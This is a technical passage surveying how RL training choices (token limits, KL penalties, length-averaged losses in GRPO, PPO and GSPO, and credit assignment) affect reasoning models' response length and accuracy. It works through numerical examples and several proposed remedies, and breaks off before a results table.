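Two correct responses have the same *r*, so the ratio between their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. If the reference model was four times as likely to write a certain long solution as a certain short one, the trained model will be too. The penalty thus preserves the reference model's tendency to write long or short solutions, including any wasteful length it may have learned by imitating another model's long traces.

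A penalty for diverging from the starting model can even make responses longer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* reports a stretch of training in which responses lengthened while that divergence fell. The model may have been returning to its original, longer style. Ayoub and colleagues instead update the reference model as training proceeds, so the penalty slows change without tying the model to its starting point. They did this because they found that a discount could otherwise make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason.

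### When truncation is common

If many rollouts reach the limit, the training budget itself becomes a price on length. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open reasoning models, expresses this as a product. For any problem,

expected reward = (share of rollouts that finish) × (accuracy of those that finish).

A model can increase the product by reasoning better within the limit or just by finishing more often. In the checking example, one check raises accuracy from 90% to 91.55%. If the check also pushed 2% of rollouts over the limit, whether or not they were right, the expected reward would be 0.98 × 91.55%, or 89.7%, which is lower than the 90% without the check.

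The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. At the start of training, roughly 40% of its responses hit the limit. Over the first 100 steps, overall training accuracy rose, mostly because more responses finished within the limit, while accuracy among the finished responses fell sharply.

They then removed the penalty by giving truncated rollouts an advantage of zero, and responses shortened less. When they also left truncated rollouts out of the group average, the share of truncated responses rose. The zero reward for exceeding the length limit had therefore caused much of the shortening.

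Cutting off training examples has the opposite effect when no reward is involved. *s1* (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating examples. A cut-off of 4,096 tokens removed the endings of 74% of the examples, so the model was trained on few traces that ended in an answer. It averaged 20,721 tokens of reasoning on AIME problems, while a model trained on the whole examples averaged 6,984 and was more accurate.

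### The DeepScaleR runs

The best-known example of changing the token budget during training is DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Luo, Tan and colleagues trained in 2025. They started with a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 and trained it further on about 40,000 competition problems. They changed the budget to save computing time. They estimated that repeating DeepSeek's own procedure at this size, with a budget of at least 32,000 tokens, would take 70,000 GPU hours, whereas their training took 3,800.

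The model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview* describes a model trained with a plain outcome reward and a KL penalty. The token limit during training rose from about 8,000 to 16,000 at step 1,040 and to 24,000 at step 1,520. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 22.9% to 33% in the 8,000-token stage, then reached 38% with 16,000 tokens and 43% with 24,000.

Qu and colleagues re-examined the training curves and found that responses got shorter as the reward rose during the 8,000-token stage, so accuracy can improve without longer reasoning. After the move to 16,000 tokens, both length and reward rose.

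The early stage does not test the indifference argument, because truncation was common. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *FASTCURL*, found from the training logs that the 8,000-token limit cut off about 42% of responses at the start. Some of these responses were to hard problems that need long solutions. Others were to problems with many conditions, which the model verified repeatedly. For one such problem, which was to find how many dollars Elgin had from the combined money of five shoppers and five differences between them, the response ran to 74,706 characters. The limit therefore created pressure to shorten useful reasoning as well as redundant reasoning. Some of the early gain in accuracy probably came from responses that were no longer cut off, since the starting model scores 28.8% in the team's main comparison, well above the 22.9% at which the 8,000-token stage began.

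The later rise in length has several possible explanations. The larger budget removed a pressure to keep responses short, but the team also doubled the number of rollouts per problem at the same step, from 8 to 16. The model had already trained for 1,040 steps, and the KL penalty may have drawn it back towards the longer style of its starting point. There was no parallel run at 8,000 tokens for comparison. Accuracy also rose, so some of the added reasoning may have been useful.

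### Experiments that vary the budget alone

The Skywork team ran a better-controlled comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model. One run had a limit of 16,000 tokens throughout, while the other began at 8,000 and moved to 16,000 at step 540. Both used 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and all other settings matched. Responses were much shorter under the lower limit, and both length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the limit did. The pattern in DeepScaleR therefore doesn't require extra rollouts or a KL penalty. Both runs ended at about 60% on the AIME, so starting with the higher limit used more computing time without improving accuracy.

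Liu and colleagues lowered the limit further in three runs, each starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They measured accuracy and length on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training budget | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.9% | 10,177 | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 52.3% | 2,009 | 20.2% |
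| 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 | 19.2% |

Responses were shorter and less accurate under tighter limits, and accuracy fell most on the hardest problems. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, MATH500 responses shrank from 5,042 tokens to 1,795, far below the limit, although only 15% of them had exceeded it before. Apparently, a model can't learn to shorten only the responses that would otherwise be cut off. But no run had a generous limit, so the table can't separate the effect of the 8,192-token limit from that of further training.

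These experiments show that a tight token limit penalizes long responses. Whether a generous limit encourages waste is a separate question. If an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages length, raising the limit further should change little once truncation is rare. Song and colleagues came closest to testing this. They took a model whose responses averaged 6,000 to 7,000 tokens and continued its training with limits of 16,000, 24,000 or 32,000 tokens. Average accuracy over five sets of problems was 57.5%, 56.5% and 56.6%, respectively, so doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 did not improve accuracy. A direct test would compare the length of correct responses to easy problems after such runs. If those responses grew longer as the limit rose, that would mean something in training rewards length.

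## How averaging the loss over length favours long wrong answers

R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training while its accuracy rose. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues' *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* challenged the common view among researchers that such growth is a sign of a model learning to reflect and correct itself. The paper argued that part of the growth may come from GRPO's formula, which divides each rollout's loss by its length. Because an outcome reward doesn't depend on length, even a small bias in the update could determine whether responses grow.

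They also looked for reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero. Before reinforcement learning, it already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" when solving competition problems. R1-Zero reflected more often, but responses with more reflection were not necessarily more accurate.

### The weight on each token

The loss is the number that a training update tries to reduce. In GRPO, leaving out the limit on the size of each update and any KL penalty, it is the negative of

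(1/*G*) Σᵢ (1/*T*ᵢ) Σₜ *ρ*ᵢₜ *A*ᵢ.

Here *G* is the number of rollouts in the group, *T*ᵢ is the length of rollout *i* in tokens, and *A*ᵢ is its advantage. The ratio *ρ*ᵢₜ is the new probability of the rollout's token *t* divided by the old one. The factor 1/*T*ᵢ turns the sum over a rollout's tokens into an average, so each token is weighted by the rollout's advantage divided by its length.

Suppose a model attempts a problem four times. Its two correct answers are 200 and 400 tokens long, and its two wrong answers are 500 and 2,000 tokens long. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. The last column shows the weights under Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of the algorithm.

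| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight per token in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | +0.005 | +0.00025 |
| Correct | 400 | +0.0025 | +0.00025 |
| Wrong | 500 | −0.002 | −0.00025 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.0005 | −0.00025 |

GRPO discourages each token of the longest failure only a quarter as strongly as each token of the 500-token failure. If the two wrong responses are identical up to one token, where the model either gives a quick wrong answer or starts a long detour, the update penalises the quick answer four times as strongly as the detour. The detour therefore becomes more likely relative to the quick answer. Between the two correct answers, the bias favours the shorter one, because the 200-token answer gets twice the weight per token.

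*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects that this explanation overlooks the numerator, because a longer response has more tokens to add up as well as a larger number to divide by. This is true of the totals, since each of the four rollouts has a total weight of 1 or −1. But where two responses diverge, the weight on a single token determines which one becomes more likely. The paper's own proof that GRPO tends to favour the shorter of two correct answers compares the tokens that lead to each response, and it relies on the ratio of the responses' lengths.

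### Dr. GRPO and its test

Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes the divisions by response length and by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It can instead divide each rollout's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum number of generated tokens. With a constant of 2,000 and rewards that differ from the mean by 0.5, every token in the example has a weight of +0.00025 or −0.00025.

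Liu and colleagues tested the change by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on problems from the MATH set, using a plain outcome reward with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. In both runs, response length and reward rose together at first. After reward gains slowed, responses kept getting longer under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On five sets of test problems, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was no worse.

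A similar pattern appeared in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had been further trained on mathematical text. Under GRPO, its accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily look like the emergence of long reasoning, but Dr. GRPO curbed the increase in length.

The later growth under GRPO therefore added little that the models needed. However, the comparison doesn't isolate length averaging, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. That division gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In a group of 16 rollouts with one correct answer, the standard deviation is 0.24, so the division multiplies the weights by about four, compared with two in an evenly split group. Removing it reduces the influence of very hard problems, where most rollouts are wrong, and that could affect length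 too.

PPO's formula does not divide by response length, but the team found that five open-source PPO implementations do. Two well-known attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in length had used such code, so length growth under PPO didn't rule out length averaging as a cause. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer but accuracy does not improve.

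### PPO when most answers are wrong

In April 2025, *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* gave a related explanation for PPO. After each token, PPO's second network estimates the reward to come. *R*, the difference between the final reward and the network's last estimate, affects the advantages of earlier tokens. A setting called λ, often 0.95, weakens this effect with distance, so a token *k* steps before the end receives λᵏ times *R*.

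In a long response, these shares add up to about 1/(1 − λ), or 20 when λ is 0.95. Averaging over the response divides that total by its length, *T*. If the network's other estimates change little from token to token, the average loss is roughly proportional to

−*R* / (*T*(1 − λ)).

Suppose a wrong answer earns −0.5, a correct one +1, and the network's last estimate is zero. A wrong response then has a loss of 0.02 at 500 tokens and 0.005 at 2,000. A correct response has a loss of −0.1 at 200 tokens and −0.05 at 400. The loss is therefore lower for the longer wrong response and the shorter correct one. If λ is 1, every token receives the full *R*, and the main term no longer depends on length. But errors in the network's estimates then grow with length and can make training unstable.

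To test this explanation, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved. Every attempt earned a reward of −0.5. The loss fell as responses grew longer, within a limit of 20,000 tokens.

This is good evidence that responses can lengthen without any gain in skill, because no long attempt ever succeeded. It is weaker evidence that the falling loss caused the growth, because the formula makes the loss fall whenever responses to failed problems get longer, whatever the cause. An update also changes the probabilities of the tokens the model has just written, rather than comparing the losses of possible lengths and choosing the lowest. *R* should shrink towards zero as the second network learns to expect failure, and the pressure towards longer responses should fade with it.

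Responses can get shorter under similar training when the problems are easier. The researchers trained the same model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 38%, 25% and 16% of the time on average. With both PPO and GRPO, responses got shorter as accuracy rose. In another experiment, they trained with PPO on only eight MATH problems. The model's average response length on MATH500 fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. They had selected a version of the model with short responses and reasonable accuracy, so another version might have kept more of the accuracy.

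### Counting the pressure on length

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* also argues that a negative advantage encourages the model to continue by making the special token that ends a response less likely. But the same advantage makes every other token in the response less likely too. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the two effects in *Cliff*.

*Cliff* proposes a training method in which another model marks the first mistake in a wrong response. An appendix analyses how ordinary GRPO affects response length. The analysis assumes that the loss is not averaged separately over each rollout, so every token carries its rollout's full advantage. Because ordinary tokens continue a response and the end token stops it, Han and colleagues add up the weights on ordinary tokens and subtract the weights on end tokens.

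A finished rollout of *T* tokens has *T* − 1 ordinary tokens and one end token, so it contributes *A*(*T* − 2). Because the advantages in a group sum to zero, the −2 terms cancel. The total is

Φ = Σᵢ *A*ᵢ*T*ᵢ = *N*σ(*L*₊ − *L*₋).

*N* is the number of rollouts, σ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and *L*₊ and *L*₋ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong ones. A positive Φ means the model is pushed towards longer responses. In the group of four, the correct answers average 300 tokens and the wrong ones 1,250, so Φ is 4 × 0.5 × (300 − 1,250), or −1,900. Without length averaging, this group would push the model towards shorter responses. It would push towards longer ones only if the correct answers were longer on average than the wrong ones. Responses still grew early in training under Dr. GRPO, possibly because longer attempts at the same problem were more likely to succeed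 at that stage.

For GRPO with length averaging, the same count divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so the total becomes −2 Σᵢ *A*ᵢ/*T*ᵢ, which is −0.01 for the group of four. The two totals are on different scales, but both are negative. Length averaging therefore favours the longer failure over the shorter one, but the group as a whole does not push the model towards longer responses.

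A short wrong answer can change that. Suppose both correct answers take 600 tokens, and the wrong ones take 300 and 2,000. Without averaging, the total is −1,100, which still favours shorter responses. With averaging, it is +0.001, which favours longer ones. The 300-token wrong answer now has a weight of −0.0033 per token, the strongest in the group, while the 2,000-token one has only −0.0005. On problems where a model sometimes guesses quickly and wrongly, length averaging could therefore make responses longer even though correct answers are shorter on average.

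The count is only a rough guide to what training will do. It treats every token as an equal opportunity to stop, but a model rarely gives much probability to ending its response in the middle of a calculation. It also assumes that every rollout finishes, but truncated rollouts have no end token and usually add pressure to shorten responses.

### GSPO and collapsing responses

The effect of length averaging can depend on the rest of the algorithm. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan (2026) judge its effect in GRPO "not very significant", because correct and wrong rollouts contribute about equally to each update. In the group of four, the correct rollouts' weights total +2 and the wrong ones' total −2. GRPO still favours the longer wrong answer despite this balance, and the researchers did not compare GRPO with and without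 dividing the loss by length.

They find a larger effect in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO). Both GRPO and GSPO ignore parts of a batch whose probabilities have already changed too much. GRPO does this token by token, while GSPO drops whole responses, so it discards far more tokens. Under a common setting that lets probabilities rise more than they fall, GSPO drops more wrong responses than correct ones. If it dropped both wrong answers in the group of four, only the weights of +0.005 and +0.0025 would remain. The update would then favour the shorter correct answer, with nothing from the wrong answers to offset this.

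The Meituan team compared the algorithms on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can also read images, changing only the loss. Responses got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. When the team added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning, responses got longer under GSPO too.

Their correction multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division. They tested it on two text-only models.

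| Model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, corrected | AIME 2024 accuracy, GSPO | AIME 2024 accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

Removing the division by response length made responses 51% and 63% longer here, whereas Dr. GRPO, which also removes it, produced shorter ones. The results are compatible because averaging the loss over length favours both short correct answers and long wrong ones. When GSPO discards many of the wrong answers, the preference for short correct ones has the larger effect, so removing the division makes responses longer.

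The Meituan team takes the faster growth in length as a sign of greater capability, an inference that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* had questioned a year earlier. Accuracy rose along with length, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the extra tokens the models needed.

Responses can also collapse under plain GRPO. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* describes another run with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems, this time using GRPO with a reward of 0 for every failure. All the advantages were therefore zero, so length averaging had no effect. Responses still soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The researchers suggest that short responses incur a smaller KL penalty. That explanation is incomplete, because an unchanged model would have incurred no penalty.

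Collapse is a concern in audio reasoning too. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) say their method avoids both collapse and unbounded growth in the length of reasoning. They note that a model rewarded only for its final answer can choose the right option without reasoning soundly about the recording. If a bare answer succeeds as often as a reasoned one, averaging the loss over length gives the bare answer more weight per token.

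### Whether an unbiased update can ignore length

Removing the division gives every token equal weight, but the 2,000-token failure then accounts for 65% of the total weight in the group of four. He, Luo and colleagues warn in *ΔL Normalization* that large differences in length make updates noisy and training unstable. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) likewise concludes that longer responses have more influence on the update when one reward covers the whole response, but adds that this does not necessarily encourage the model to write more.

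In July 2026, Ding and colleagues addressed this conflict in *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*. According to Schwab's *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026), they study whether a gradient can be both correct and neutral towards length in different classes of policies. Their results depend on explicit assumptions about which policies a model can realize.

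An update is unbiased if, on average, it follows the gradient of the expected reward. To achieve this, the standard formula adds up a rollout's tokens and gives each one the full advantage. Whether such an update can also be length-invariant depends on what that means:

- If it means that every response has the same total weight, the update has to divide by length, which generally changes its average direction.
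- If it means that training leaves the average length unchanged, the two goals conflict whenever correct and wrong answers differ in length. Making the 2,000-token failure rarer shortens the average response, and there is no reason to prevent that.
- If it means that length does not affect the choice between equally rewarded responses, the two goals can be compatible. In the simple case where an update scales each response's probability according to its weight per token, Dr. GRPO leaves the odds between the two wrong answers unchanged, while GRPO shifts them towards the longer one.

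An impossibility theorem that uses either of the first two meanings would therefore be no argument against removing the preference for long failures.

A biased update may still improve the model. Schwab studied length averaging with one rollout per problem instead of GRPO's groups. If the model can freely adjust the probability of every outcome, and each outcome is always either right or wrong, a small length-averaged step along the natural gradient does not lower the chance of success. The natural gradient measures step size by how much the probabilities change.

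With an ordinary gradient, a length-averaged update can lower the chance of success. In Schwab's example, a model has a 10% chance of failing after 100 steps, a 10% chance of succeeding after one step, and an 80% chance of succeeding after 100 steps. Length averaging gives the one-step success 100 times as much weight per step as the long one. The update raises the model's score for the one-step success and lowers its scores for the other two outcomes. Because the long success is more common than failure, its score falls further, and the chance of failure rises. With these probabilities, this happens only if the long success takes more than about 33 times as many steps as the short one. In a separate simulation, training with length averaging lost ground at first, but later recovered and overtook training without it.

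## How credit for a correct answer reaches the reasoning that follows it

Even without length averaging, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the ages trace were a training rollout with an advantage of +1, the update would give each of the last 548 tokens the same credit as each of the 512 that led to the answer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) noted that because GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, it can't both encourage concise reasoning and discourage the words that trigger overthinking in the same rollout. Later that year, *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) split correct responses at the point where the answer appears and gave the redundant steps after it a separate advantage. In June 2026, Wei and colleagues asked whether shared credit makes a model overthink more as training goes on.

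### Checking before and after the answer

The researchers used GRPO and rewards like R1-Zero's to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model previously trained only to continue text. In rollouts that reached the correct answer, they counted how many words associated with checking came before the answer first appeared and how many came after. Both counts rose during training as accuracy on the 2024 AIME increased.

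More checking before the model reaches an answer may well be useful. In one problem, the model had to find how many minutes a 9-kilometre walk takes, including a stop at a coffee shop. Early in training, it worked out 3 hours and 24 minutes but gave 344 as its final answer. Later in training, it converted the time correctly and answered 204. Later still, it wrote 204, went through the speeds and times again, and then repeated the same answer.

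Failed rollouts often contain no correct answer, so they have no point of emergence to count from. To compare them with successful ones, Wei and colleagues counted how often each rollout repeated its own final answer. Successful rollouts did so more often than failed rollouts on the same problem, though the difference was slight at the start of training. They suggest that it grows through a feedback loop:

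1. Successful rollouts contain slightly more rechecking than failed ones.
2. Their positive advantage covers the rechecking as well as the solution.
3. The updated model rechecks more often.
4. The next successful rollouts contain more rechecking, which again receives positive credit.

To show how credit reaches the later text, they write the update approximately as

*g* ≈ E[(*A*/*Z*) (Σ *ψ*ₛ before emergence + Σ *ψ*ₛ after emergence)].

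Here *ψ*ₛ is the change to the model that makes sentence *s* more likely, *A* is the rollout's advantage and *Z* is the number of sentences in its trace. The same *A* multiplies both sums. This first-order approximation leaves out the limit on the size of each update and the text written after the trace. It also doesn't imply that training reinforces everything after emergence, which according to the paper happens when the extra text correlates with success.

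### When equal credit cancels out

Even if rechecking is associated with success, training may not reinforce it. Suppose a model has just reached the right answer, 40. It rechecks with a probability of 0.6 and stops with a probability of 0.4, and its final answer is right either way. In ten such rollouts, it rechecks six times and stops four times on average, and every rollout has an advantage of +1.

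In a standard policy-gradient update with two options, the push towards the chosen option is proportional to the probability of the other one. The six rollouts that recheck push towards rechecking by 0.4 each, or 2.4 in total. The four that stop push towards stopping by 0.6 each, also 2.4. These pushes cancel, so needless rechecking receives positive credit but doesn't become more likely on average. The two totals may differ in any one batch, but random variation favours stopping as often as rechecking.

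The same reasoning applies if something else causes both success and repetition. For instance, a rollout that finds an answer early has more room to repeat it. The average update depends on whether rechecking from a given point makes success more likely than stopping there. Length averaging would even favour stopping, because it gives more weight to each token in the shorter correct rollout.

The feedback loop therefore works only if rechecking improves the chance of success on some problems. It may do so on hard problems, where the first answer is often wrong. A model that learned to recheck there might also recheck answers that were already right, since it has no answer key to tell them from wrong ones. Wei and colleagues did not test whether rechecking caused the greater success.

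### Dynamic Rollout Editing

Their remedy, Dynamic Rollout Editing, creates a shorter version of a rollout that keeps reasoning after the answer has emerged. For each problem, the method goes through these steps:

1. Sample four rollouts and locate answer emergence in each.
2. Starting there, try successive sentence endings as places to stop. At each one, add a "Final Answer" heading and let the model complete it. Choose the first place where this forced answer is correct and the model closes its reasoning.
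3. Keep the trace up to that place, discard the rest of the reasoning and let the model write a new response to the user.
4. Accept the edit if the new response is also correct. Otherwise, use an unedited copy of the rollout.
5. Score accepted edits 1, other correct rollouts 0 and wrong rollouts −1, then compute advantages across all eight.

The second step guards against stopping in the middle of a calculation. If all four original rollouts are correct and the method accepts an edit of each, the four edits score 1 and the four originals score 0, which gives them advantages of +1 and −1. With ordinary GRPO, the model would have learned nothing from the four original rollouts.

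Applying an advantage of −1 to the whole original response would also discourage the reasoning that led to the answer, which the edited response shares. The method therefore excludes that shared reasoning in the original from the update, so the penalty applies only to the discarded continuation. The method also changes GRPO's limit on updates. The model would rarely have stopped where the edit does, so the first tokens of the new ending start with low probabilities. The ordinary limit can remove the learning signal as soon as those probabilities begin to rise, but the modified limit keeps part of it.

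The researchers applied the method to three Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length, training only on mathematics problems. The table gives averages over three years of the AIME, a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of programming problems.

| Model | Before this training | After GRPO | After Dynamic Rollout Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 tokens, 71.8% | 16,739 tokens, 71.5% | 12,545 tokens, 72.3% |
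| Qwen3-8B | 13,609 tokens, 63.6% | 13,365 tokens, 63.2% | 10,572 tokens, 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572 tokens, 80.8% | 13,238 tokens, 78.7% | 10,979 tokens, 79.8% |

Traces were shorter than the original models' by 22% to 32% on the AIME, 23% to 30% on science and 8% to 17% on programming. Accuracy on science and programming stayed within two percentage points of the original.

On selected AIME problems, most of the reduction in length came after the answer first appeared. In one lottery problem, the original model wrote about 12,200 characters after reaching the answer, 116, and the trained model wrote 32 characters. The reasoning before the answer also shrank, from roughly 10,600 characters to 7,200.

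These results show that a model can learn to leave out much of the reasoning after answer emergence with little loss of accuracy. They are weaker evidence that shared credit caused that reasoning. Ordinary GRPO slightly shortened the reasoning of all three models, so the comparison cannot show that the remedy prevents growth. The researchers also chose which version of the edited model to report partly by length. They took the first version whose whole trace was shorter, on average, than the original model's reasoning up to answer emergence, but generally reported the other methods after 100 training steps.

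Removing the protection for the shared part of the trace gives better evidence about credit. Without it, the model shortened its reasoning before answer emergence more than any other version did, and its accuracy later declined. Negative credit meant for the continuation apparently also reached the useful reasoning.

### A control with shuffled credit

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, tested more directly whether it matters which steps get the credit. Their method, RECAP, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to label which earlier steps each step depends on, without showing it the correct answer. RECAP then passes credit backwards from the final answer through these links, so a step that nothing later uses receives little. It also adjusts each step's credit for whether the step made the correct answer more likely, an idea related to rewarding progress.

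On four mathematics tests, RECAP shortened the responses of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 8% to 31% compared with GRPO and raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.7 points. The share of steps that were dead ends, with no link to the final answer, was 20% to 25% under GRPO and 5% to 6% under RECAP, depending on which of three models labelled the steps.

The researchers then shuffled the dependency scores among the steps of each rollout. Average length barely changed, from 352 tokens to 340, but accuracy fell from 81.9% to 79.1%. Shorter responses are poor evidence that a method has found the redundant steps, because misplaced credit can shorten them too. The drop in accuracy supports the view that sharing credit equally among steps wastes information about which ones helped.

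Equal credit doesn't necessarily make responses longer. When the same team trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with ordinary GRPO, its MATH500 responses shrank from 2,488 tokens to 1,347. The GRPO model's responses were shorter than RECAP's on all four tests, but its accuracy was 2.0 to 5.4 points lower. The 8,192-token limit during training may have encouraged shorter responses.

### Longer responses to problems already solved

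Shared credit can't directly explain longer responses to a problem that every rollout solves, because every advantage there is zero. Yet *Anti-Length Shift* found in January 2026 that responses grew longer during reinforcement learning even on problems that the model always solved at the start of training. The average length rose both on training problems and on test problems that the updates never used.

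The longer responses to test problems must reflect something the model learned elsewhere, because test problems contribute nothing to the updates. Growth on training problems is harder to interpret, since a training problem can occasionally produce a wrong rollout later on, which provides some learning signal. Supervised fine-tuning from the same base model also lengthened responses to solved problems, although it doesn't use advantages.

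The proposed explanation is that habits useful on hard problems spread to easy ones because one model handles both. During reinforcement learning, words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce another check or a new approach, became more frequent on both easy and hard problems, with a larger increase on hard ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because longer responses usually contain more of these words whatever made them longer, and the paper's list also includes ordinary connecting words such as "so" and "then".

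Two other studies vary the difficulty of the training problems. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models separately on easy, medium and hard problems. Training on easy problems strengthened internal features linked to direct calculation and concise answers, and responses became shorter. Training on hard problems often strengthened features linked to filler phrases and other surface patterns.

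Developers often remove easy problems from training because they provide little or no signal. Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shorter but not Worse* that this skews training towards long responses. They kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight when training Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, without a length penalty. Average response length across six tests fell from 11,491 tokens to 5,712, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 73.3% to 70.0%.

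It is unclear how much of this was due to the easy problems. Training had a limit of about 16,000 tokens, which cut off more than 15% of early responses, and the researchers ran no comparison without the easy problems. On GSM-Plus, a set of simple arithmetic problems, responses became 5.6% longer. This weakens the case that easy problems teach brevity, since one would expect shorter responses there too.

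### Dynamic Outlier Truncation

The remedy in *Anti-Length Shift*, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, acts only when every rollout in a group is correct. It sets a cut-off at three standard deviations above the group's mean rollout length. If a rollout exceeds the cut-off by at least 32 tokens, the method truncates it to the cut-off length and scores it again.

Suppose 31 correct rollouts have 1,000 tokens each and a 32nd, also correct, has 5,000. The mean is 1,125 tokens and the standard deviation about 696, so the method cuts the long rollout to about 3,200 tokens. If the cut removes its final answer, its reward falls to 0. GRPO then gives it an advantage of about −5.6 and each of the others about +0.18. A single outlier can therefore produce a strong signal against length on a problem that would otherwise give no training signal. Hard problems are exempt as long as at least one rollout fails.

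With the full training recipe, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30.0% to 52.2%, while its responses shrank from 15,498 tokens to 5,151. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 62.6% and length fell from 13,088 tokens to 4,903.

But most of the reduction in length in the smaller model came from other parts of the training method, which included a limit of about 8,000 tokens during training. Without outlier truncation, the model still reached 51.5% accuracy with 6,879 tokens. Truncation reduced length by a further 25% on the AIME. On the easier AMC competition problems, it reduced length by 35%, from 4,851 tokens to 3,140, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.6%.

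The comparison still supports the idea that habits spread between problems. The method altered fewer than 0.5% of training responses, all on problems the model already solved reliably, yet responses became shorter on the AIME, where the model failed about half the time. Applying the cut-off to all groups lowered AIME accuracy to 47.8% and saved almost no further tokens, which suggests that unusually long attempts at hard problems are often worth keeping. But outlier truncation would discourage long responses whatever caused them, so its success doesn't show that the excess length came from hard problems.

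### Credit for the stretches between answers

A trace that reaches the right answer and then abandons it for a wrong one creates the opposite credit problem, because GRPO penalizes the successful reasoning along with the mistake. In July 2026, *Know When to Stop* proposed DASH, a method that targets this drift instead of length. DASH splits the trace at the answers the model writes during its reasoning, such as boxed results, and credits each segment according to whether the answer at its end is right.

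Suppose a model is counting the numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5. It writes 30, corrects this to 40, confirms 40 and then returns to 30. If the rollout's advantage is −1, the two methods treat it as follows.

| Part of the trace | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first answer, 30 | −1 | weakly positive |
| From 30 to 40 | −1 | +1 |
| From 40 to 40 again | −1 | positive, but smaller |
| From 40 back to 30 | −1 | negative, growing from −1 to −3 |

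Each repeated confirmation of an answer adds less reward than the last, so the model gains little by continuing to confirm it. A trace that finds the correct answer and then drifts away from it also receives a slightly higher reward than one that never finds it, and this bonus shrinks as the part after the drift gets longer.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia and tested it on four sets of hard mathematics problems. Adding DASH raised average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5% with GRPO and from 58.1% to 59.5% with Dr. GRPO. But accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 50.3% to 47.5%. Adding DASH to GRPO raised average accuracy by 1.5 points in an OLMo model and by 4.1 points in a Phi-4 model.

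Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO changed average response length by only 0.03% but made phrases that announce a change of approach 41% less common. These results support the explanation that penalizing a whole failed trace can discourage useful reasoning within it, but not the claim that shared credit makes responses longer. DASH scales its credit by the size of the rollout's advantage, so problems that every rollout solves still provide no training signal.

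Dividing traces into segments may not improve accuracy by itself. When the researchers removed any one of four components from the version based on GRPO, average accuracy fell below that of ordinary GRPO. The largest drop, to 54.6%, came from removing the extra reward for traces that found the right answer before drifting. That reward changes how whole rollouts rank against one another, as well as how much credit their segments receive.

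## How much reasoning is redundant, and when it turns right answers wrong

Several training methods aim to remove the reasoning that follows a correct answer, so the most they can save depends on how much of it models write. To estimate this, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced several mid-sized models to answer after every sentence of a trace and looked for the last point at which the answer changed. Roughly half of the reasoning came after that point. The measure needs no answer key, so it also counts reasoning written after a model settles on a wrong answer.

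### Reasoning after the last change of answer

The researchers tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions, solving mathematics problems with short numerical answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B:

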